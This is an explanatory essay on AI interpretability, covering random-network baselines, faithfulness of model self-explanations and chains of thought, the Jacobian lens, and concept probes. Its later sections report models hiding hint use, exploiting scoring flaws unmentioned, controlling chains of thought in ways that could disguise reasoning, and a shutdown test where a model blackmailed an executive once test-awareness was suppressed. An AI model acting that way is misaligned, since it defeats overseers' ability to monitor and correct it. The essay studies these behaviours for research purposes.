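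The other precaution is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. The fault lay in their statistics, as they had meant to demonstrate. In the same spirit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing each finding with what the method reports for copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the real network, then

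p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is the usual statistical measure of how easily chance could have produced the result. With 100 copies, none of which does as well, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

In one trial, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. They beat random guessing at every layer, which researchers might once have reported as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But no layer did significantly better than the 100 random copies. Much of the information the probes used must have come from the words of the reviews, and even a network that had learned nothing preserved it. The Dallas result is hard to imagine in a random network, which can't name any capitals and so has no "Austin" to turn into "Sacramento". A good score without such a visible effect needs to be compared with scores from random networks.

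### Is there one explanation underneath?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network has a single underlying explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, after the German prefix for "original". This is the ideal account of how the network behaves on a set of inputs, in terms of the structures it formed in training. Strictly speaking, an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it matches the ur-explanation.

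Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science. Theories about electrons make very accurate predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed, so we should believe in electrons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first argue that a network that does well on new data must have internal structure that corresponds to something in the world, or its success would be a miracle. They then argue that it would be a miracle for an explanation of the network to correctly predict the activations at each layer, and correctly describe their effects, if it were nowhere near the truth.

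The first half gives good reason to think that there is something in a network to find, but it doesn't show that only one description of it is correct. A network computes only one set of activations on a given input, so there is only one correct full trace, but nobody can use it. The dispute is about shorter descriptions, and several of those might explain the network's success equally well.

The second half of the argument is weaker the more easily a false explanation could pass. In the XOR network, thousands of incompatible explanations fit, so most of them must be wrong about something, and it took no miracle for them to fit. In the Dallas case, it is hard to think of a rival explanation that would have predicted Sacramento, Atlanta and Constantinople in advance. The argument is convincing when an explanation has made several surprising predictions that its rivals did not share, and weak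 when it has only fitted a small set of yes-or-no answers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows that a network might implement one particular algorithm, but argues that recovering it requires evidence that rules out the alternatives, so the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised remains. Where the evidence can't decide, researchers should report all the explanations that fit, for example "either pathway suffices", rather than only the one their method happened to return.

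Further work sometimes resolves a conflict between explanations. The two teams who proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task had each found part of the structure. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, later found more of it and gave a fuller description that partly united the two explanations. They could use this description to prove that many of the networks would be accurate, which they couldn't do with either of the earlier explanations.

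Work from 2026 has begun to measure how common rival explanations are outside toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. If that holds up, explanations will be most ambiguous for borderline cases, which are often the ones people dispute.

Other studies disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits with different parts that carried out the same computation. The choice between such circuits hardly matters to someone who asks why the model gave its answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied the analysis across choices that a careful researcher could defend, and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.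 A company that had to file one explanation with a regulator could then pick the most flattering one, and each step of its analysis would still look defensible.

Whether rival explanations are harmless therefore depends on the question. Suppose two circuits both fit a lender's network. The applicant can ignore the difference if both run from missed payments to refusal through different neurons, but neither she nor a court can ignore it if one runs through her postcode and the other through her income. In the second case, researchers should look for a swap on which the two circuits predict different outputs, as with h1, before telling her anything about either.

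Another approach is to build networks that need less checking. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes image networks that compute a weight for every pixel and then add up the weighted pixels to get the answer. The weights serve as the explanation, and they can't be invented afterwards because the network uses them to produce its output. However, one version classified images accurately while its weights picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Its early layers had already determined the answer, and the network then produced weights that added up to it. The weights therefore explained the final sum but not how the network had reached the answer.

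## Can a system report its own reasons?

One way to explain a language model's output is to ask the model, which requires no access to its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts this as the main practical advantage of using a model as its own explainer, since anyone can type a follow-up question into a chat window. The answer will usually sound sensible, but it is harder to establish whether it has anything to do with how the model reached its output. Psychologists faced the same difficulty when studying people, long before language models existed.

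### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked about it directly.

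Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the process behind a choice and name a plausible cause instead. On their view, the shoppers who cited a finer knit were not lying. As evidence, they noted that people's accounts of their own behaviour closely resembled the guesses of observers who had only heard a description of the situation. This suggests testing self-knowledge by whether people can tell us more about their own reasons than a well-informed outsider could guess.

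People can sometimes report their own reasons accurately. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that human introspection is genuine but works mostly for slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who has just done a long sum on paper can usually say which digits she carried, but not how she recognised her mother's face.

### Hints that change the answer

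A language model can explain its answer afterward, or it can write a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps, before answering. The chain of thought seems to be better evidence of the model's reasons, because the model computes its answer partly from that text.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation of its own answer can mislead. They gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

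Chen and colleagues repeated the idea in 2025 with models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. There were six kinds of hint. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably changed its answer, and an honest chain of thought should have mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which applies a test of this kind to 12 models, defines the score as

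faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint) ÷ (all answers the hint changed)

If a hint changes 40 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 6 of them, the rate is 15 per cent. Chen and colleagues often found rates below 20 per cent. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), rewarding models for correct answers raised the rate at first, but it soon levelled off. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in how training scored them did not mention that either. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports a 2026 experiment by Walden and Wanner in which models denied relying on a hint even when asked afterwards to reflect on it, much as the shoppers denied the effect of position.

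Similar failures also occur without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. The model's explanation for each answer presents the facts about X and Y as having settled it, but they can't have settled both.

A chain of thought is more reliable when the model needs it. If a problem takes more steps than the network can complete in one pass through its layers, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and use them in later steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so the later text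 looks like reasoning but plays little part in producing the answer.

That condition now holds for fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the leading developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do far more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, and its results suggested that the chain of thought was less faithful in some scenarios. The model is also much better than its predecessors at changing its chain of thought when asked. A model would need that kind of control to disguise its reasoning, but having it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra does so in ordinary use.

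Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its chain of thought than an earlier Gemini model, after adjusting for length. These results are hard to compare because each developer uses its own tests. A hint test can catch a model justifying an answer it had already reached, but not a model that hides information in its choice of words. To detect that, researchers have to paraphrase the chain of thought and see whether the model's performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of such tests.

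### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers infer the process from changes in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues, who used circuit tracing to study the Dallas question, could compare a model's account with a trace of its internal steps. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features roughly estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

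This is a confabulation, a fluent explanation containing claims that are false of the process it describes. Checking sums could not have revealed it, because the schoolbook method always gives the right total, so the account is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. A model could come to give such an account without any intent to deceive. Training on sums rewards any procedure that produces the right digits, while training on people's writing teaches the model how people describe addition, and the procedure it learns need not match that description.

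In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such failures are unavoidable. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the first output. If the second run has no access to these, its text can't reflect them except by luck. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. In a well-known New York case, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had cited were real. ChatGPT answered that they were, and the lawyers filed a brief that cited invented cases.

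The argument depends on the claim about access, which is too strong for today's language models. Within a conversation, the attention mechanism lets a model draw on activations it computed for earlier text as well as on the text itself. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a suitable standard, which is that a self-report counts as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause what the report says. Researchers can test whether any reports meet that standard.

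### Words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a method for finding the internal states that a model could put into words. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The final version of the list determines the score of each possible next token. The researchers asked how a small change to the list at a middle layer would alter the final lists at the same position and every later one. They called their tool the Jacobian lens because a table of such effects is called a Jacobian.

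The effects vary from one text to another. The researchers therefore averaged them over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and position t, and the fraction is the change in the final list at position t′ for each unit of change in h_ℓ,t. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last step:

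word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the list, W_U converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To simplify, suppose the list is a single number, and raising it by 1 adds 3 to the score of "spider" in one text, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average effect is 2, so an activation of 1.5 adds 3 to the reading for "spider". Averaging across texts separates the model's general readiness to produce a word from whatever it was doing in any one text.

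The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, "8". When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

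Another experiment tested self-report. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to name the thought. When they inserted the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it later reported lightning. It named the planted concept in most trials. An earlier internal state had therefore caused the content of a later report, which Sarkar had argued could not happen. The result is modest, because naming a concept that is present is easier than saying what effect the concept had.

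The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment, and the researchers call the set of all such small mixtures the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but has a disproportionate effect on the model's reports. In one test, the model selected an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the item's internal representation into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Replacing only the small part with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the large part.

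### What works without the J-space

To find out what the J-space is for, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it by removing the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position across a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a review was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. It was also worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets than a smaller model with an intact J-space.

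Suppressing the J-space harmed the model's answers to maths problems much less when the model could write out its working. This fits the earlier finding about tasks that need reasoning, since the model doesn't have to hold written results in the J-space.

A more precise experiment separated using a fact from reporting it. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, where before the swap it had named Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes two routes for using the same fact, with the swap disrupting only the route that leads to report and flexible reasoning.

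Line length is an even clearer example. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, the model has to keep track of the number of characters in each line. No number appeared in the J-space during this task, and replacing the J-space patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

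Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought, a small store of information that many specialised parts of the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, accept much of the comparison and call the finding a landmark. But they note that the brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass and forms no lasting memories of a conversation. They suspect that the model's limits on self-report resemble people's, citing the addition example, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. None of this depends on whether the model has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

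Other researchers have supported parts of the result. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The invited review *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the main claims but expects the lens to have limited use, mainly for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, on open models, the lens picks out slowly changing features tied to the output better than other simple methods do. But *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of the measured effect comes from nearby words and a few particular positions, and treats the rest as noise.

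The lens is also only an approximation. It can name a concept only if a single token does, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Some readings make no sense to anyone. The researchers don't know how information gets into the J-space, and can't predict which tasks will need it. Nor does the lens show how concepts fit together. If a lender used a language model and the lens showed "payment", "hospital" and "refuse", nobody could tell from the words whether the applicant's hospital stay had counted as an excuse or as a further risk. (Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, can express such relations but may confabulate.)

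### What a sincere model could tell us

A model that honestly reported the contents of its J-space could often name the intermediate results in its reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. An honest model could say that it got 21 and doubled it. If it adds the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does, it probably couldn't say how it got 21, because that happens in the automatic steps between intermediate results. This is close to the limit Dehaene and Naccache describe in people.

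Some considerations would be unavailable to report. For example, a model that had just broken a line after 46 characters would have had no character count in its J-space. If someone then asked about the line's length, the model could bring the count into its J-space and answer correctly. But the answer would come from looking at the line again, as an outsider might, rather than from a record of what caused the break.

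A sincere model could also report something that had no influence on its output. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space even while the model was continuing the passage, but swapping it for "French" didn't change the continuation. After the swap, the model would have said the language was French while still writing Spanish. For the same reason, finding a consideration with the lens doesn't show that it affected the output.

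For someone affected by a decision, the most worrying reasons are those that work like the line count. A lender's model might have learned to treat applicants from certain postcodes slightly worse, and to do so automatically. If an applicant asks why it refused her and it mentions her missed payments, it could be reporting everything it can and still leave out what made the difference. Comparing its decisions on applications that differ only in postcode would reveal the effect, but questioning it more closely, or training it to be more honest in the ordinary sense, might not.

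### Evidence, if someone checks it

Sarkar accepts asking models for explanations but objects to treating the answers as accounts of how the model produced its output. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and a model can help with that. Sarkar suggests that a model asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

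Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that self-explanations also carry information about the model. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each judgment. Other models, acting as observers, then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

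gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations produced gains of between 11 and 37 per cent. The average gain was largest for diabetes cases, at 43 per cent, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent.

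Mayne and colleagues also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, replacing each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with an outsider's. So the models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but around nine-tenths of the benefit came from things an outsider could have said.

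Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it swerved into the men. Explanations that improve predictions on average can therefore still mislead the person who receives one. The test also measures how well explanations help observers predict a model's choices, not whether they describe the steps the model took. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead anyone, so the results may not apply to models that do.

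Researchers with access to a model's activations can sometimes check a stated reason directly. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed J-space patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". With these suppressed, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its belief that it was in a test had therefore helped to keep it from blackmail, as its reasoning implied. But that belief was not the only reason, since the model still declined in the other 167 runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

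However, looking inside a model doesn't always help explain its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools added nothing to what could be learned from the transcript alone about why Qwen3-8B, a small open model, behaved as it did.

### Training models to report better

If training never made a model's descriptions agree with its processes, developers could try adding training that does. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained a model to admit when a cue had influenced it, then trained it further with rewards for following misleading cues. Afterwards, 6 per cent of its responses exploited a cue without saying so, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had skipped the first stage.

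Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, on self-consistency, proposes a more general target. Researchers would change the factors in a question that the model's explanation gave as decisive, then reward the model if its new answer was the one the explanation implied. If the explanation for refusing an applicant was missed payments, the model would have to approve the same applicant without them to earn the reward. This would reward accurate explanations, but a model could also earn the reward by changing its decisions to fit its explanations.

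*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their internal procedures, and recommends checking the descriptions with stricter methods when the stakes are high. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to report habits they had picked up in earlier training, since models not trained to report them do so unreliably. It leaves open whether its models consult anything internal when they report these habits. A model could learn which descriptions usually go with which habits without introspecting, and the test with outsiders would be one way to check for this.

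Better scores may also reflect a narrower improvement than they suggest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do well on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on another. A model that has learned to admit to using planted hints may not have learned to report other influences. Researchers can reward it for admitting to hints because they know the right answer, but they don't know the right answer for most of the things that influence an ordinary output.

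Gurnee and colleagues tried the reverse, changing how a model behaves by training what it would say about itself. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that appealed to principles such as honesty. When they tested it without interruptions, its dishonesty score for reporting software bugs that it had supposedly made up fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the most dishonest. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and suppressing them raised the score to 0.22.

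An explanation tool doesn't change the network it explains, but in this case training a model to state certain principles caused those principles to affect its behavior. They may or may not be its motivating reasons, but a model trained this way would have better grounds for citing honesty as a reason than it had before.

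## Do researchers' concepts match the ones the system uses?

The Jacobian lens can find only concepts named by a single word, and other methods have their own limits. A probe for spam, for example, can only show how well the activations separate spam from other email. If a system groups its inputs differently, researchers may find nothing, or find something similar enough to mislead them. This happened when two teams used different labels to study a small network trained on the board game Othello, and they disagreed about how it stored the board.

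### A network that never saw the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

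In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on such lists to predict a legal next move, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. After training on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A network trained without any games that used one of the four possible openings still made illegal choices only 0.02 per cent of the time, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

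Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got wrong on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and about 25 per cent wrong on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a way that was nonlinear "in an essential way".

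They also showed that the network used this information. They altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

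Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation: it carries information about something, the network uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. The probes are evidence of the first condition. The interventions are evidence of the other two, because the altered network chose moves for a board position that differed from the actual one.

### Mine and yours

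Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. A black disc is "mine" when it is black's turn and "yours" when it is white's. With these labels, a linear probe was enough to recover the board state.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
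|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the network stores a number m for each disc, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a score such as

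score = a × m + b × t + c

For black discs, (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the probe's scores for these two cases add up to 2c. For white discs, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those scores also add up to 2c. No choice of weights can therefore give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one, which is the "exclusive or" problem again.

A linear probe could still learn which squares were empty. About 53 per cent of squares were, so a probe that recognised those and guessed the colour of the rest would get 53 + 23.5 = 76.5 per cent right, close to the 75 per cent in the table. The nonlinear probe could do the multiplication itself. Some of the complexity that Li and colleagues found in the network therefore came from their probe having to translate "mine" into "black".

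The new labels also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, while Nanda and colleagues only added a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors per position. When they added an "empty" direction to erase a disc, the network made 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 under the nonlinear method.

Both teams were right that the network represents the board and uses that representation. But the representation looked complicated when discs were labelled black or white, and simple when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see black and white discs, but a network that predicts moves for both players can apply the same rule on every turn if it stores the board from the point of view of whoever is about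 to move. Nanda and colleagues admit that this is sensible in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the same labels and found that a linear probe could recover "mine" and "yours" even from a network with a single layer.

### Are "mine" and "yours" the network's own concepts?

The new labels fit much better, but they may not be the best description either. Linear probes learn a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three labels, so they treat "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" as unrelated. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each label, then combines them. It was 99 per cent accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and the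 researchers could reconstruct the linear probes from it. They suggest that the "mine" and "yours" directions may be projections of a more structured representation, in which squares and ownership are separate components.

The network also relies on more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed its predictions, so it may combine the board with some shortcut. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when Othello models generalise, they tend to rely on the set of legal next moves. Such a model might treat two quite different boards as similar because they allow the same moves, which a human player would not do.

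As the film-review probes showed, a probe may succeed by using information that is obvious from the input, so accuracy alone can't decide which labels are best. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

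If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, a probe that scores 0.6 has added 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, or 25 per cent. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score is 83 per cent of the possible gain. Garg used this approach to recheck four influential claims about what language models represent, including one about the Othello board. Some held up, but the input text largely explained others.

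### What each method assumes

Researchers could correct the Othello labels because they knew the rules of the game and could list the alternatives. They rarely have this advantage with a large language model.

Most methods start from a concept that someone has already chosen. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists what several of them require. Probes need labelled examples. Finding a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for something like politeness, requires examples that people have sorted into polite and impolite. Network Dissection compares parts of an image network with a fixed list of objects, textures, colours and similar categories. Persona vectors, which represent character traits, start from a written description of the trait. These methods are good at finding where human and machine concepts overlap, so even many successes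 give little evidence of how much lies outside the overlap.

Assumptions also shape what sparse autoencoders find, even though researchers label the components only after the tool has found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the tool assumes a network's activations are sums of separate features, with only a few active at a time. Some versions also assume that a weakly active feature can't matter much. In general, no method can separate the factors behind a set of data without some assumptions.

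Suppose a layer has two neurons. A red circle gives the activations (1, 0), a blue square gives (0, 1) and a red square gives (1, 1). A dictionary with the two entries "red" and "square" reproduces all three, using both entries for the red square. A dictionary with a third entry, "red square", also reproduces them. The first dictionary is shorter, but the second is sparser, because it needs only one entry per input instead of an average of 4/3. A researcher who prioritizes sparsity might report that the network has a special concept of red squares. The activations are the same either way, so they can't show whether it does. It might help to check whether later layers treat red squares differently from other red things and other squares.

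Features may not be separate directions. Pierucci and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle for calendar arithmetic. A tool that looks for separate features could identify all seven days without showing that they form a circle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Theory-Free Ideal" for the hope of avoiding such assumptions and, with enough data, understanding the network entirely on its own terms. They reject it because all observation is theory-laden, meaning that what people observe depends partly on the theories they bring. However many activations researchers collect, they still rely on theory to frame a question, choose a method, select which results to keep and describe them. They also have to consider their audience, because people understand an explanation through concepts they already have.

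Activations don't come with labels, so researchers have to propose them, but experiments can then show which labels fit better. For example, Nanda and colleagues proposed "mine" and "yours" for the Othello activations, and experiments showed that these fitted better than "black" and "white". The main risk is that nobody proposes the right alternative, especially if the first label seems to work.

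### The sentiment neuron

The linear probe's high error rate was a clue that black and white were poor labels, but there is no such clue when a label fits fairly well. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the text of Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and they could manipulate it to control the text the network wrote. They were not certain why the unit had appeared, but suggested that knowing a review's sentiment helps to predict what comes next.

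It became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that this was not a bad label at first glance, since the unit agreed reasonably well with a standard set of sentences that people had rated for sentiment. But they argue that the name encourages confirmation bias. Researchers like to find humanlike concepts in networks, and once they have called something "sentiment", they tend to assume that it resembles human sentiment in other respects too. Hewitt and colleagues would call it sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways. (They also propose new words as a way for people to learn machine concepts.)

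Most people would expect a complaint from a review that begins, "I wanted to love this blender." A unit that responded mainly to words like "love" might classify the sentence as positive, yet match people's judgments on nearly every other review, because customers who write "love" are usually pleased. A high average score would hide the difference, so researchers would have to collect sentences that the two concepts classify differently. Such cases are easy to find in Othello, because "black" and "mine" refer to different pieces on every second move.

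Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on careful inspection. But they assume this, and don't identify a specific way in which the sentiment neuron differs from the human concept of sentiment. Their warning about labels is sound without that assumption, though how much any particular concept differs still has to be tested.

### Do different systems arrive at the same concepts?

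There are also reasons to expect human and machine concepts to grow more alike. People and networks learn about the same world, and much of language models' training data is human writing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks can use them to recover the reality that produced them.

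Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that performed well on a range of tasks were more alike than the ones that performed poorly. They also compared image networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models agreed more closely with the image networks, despite being trained only on text. One explanation they offer is that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer are left for a network that can do many tasks. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

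Their main measure asks whether two networks agree about which items are most similar:

agreement = (nearest neighbours that both networks pick) ÷ k

Here k is the number of nearest neighbours counted in each network, usually ten. If three of an image network's ten nearest neighbours for a picture of a heron have captions that are also among the language model's ten nearest neighbours for the heron's caption, the agreement for that picture is 0.3. Researchers average this score over all the items.

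Other measures compare the similarities between all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these global measures can favour large networks by chance. Networks with more numbers per layer get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. There are 144 pairs between two 12-layer networks, and 576 between a 12-layer network and a 48-layer one.

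To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and used the resulting scores to set a threshold for chance:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Any score below the threshold counts as zero. If a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52, both have a corrected score of about 0.17, so the apparent improvement disappears. In real models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common global measure, but left it at about 0.85 for nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to one another, but found little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement.

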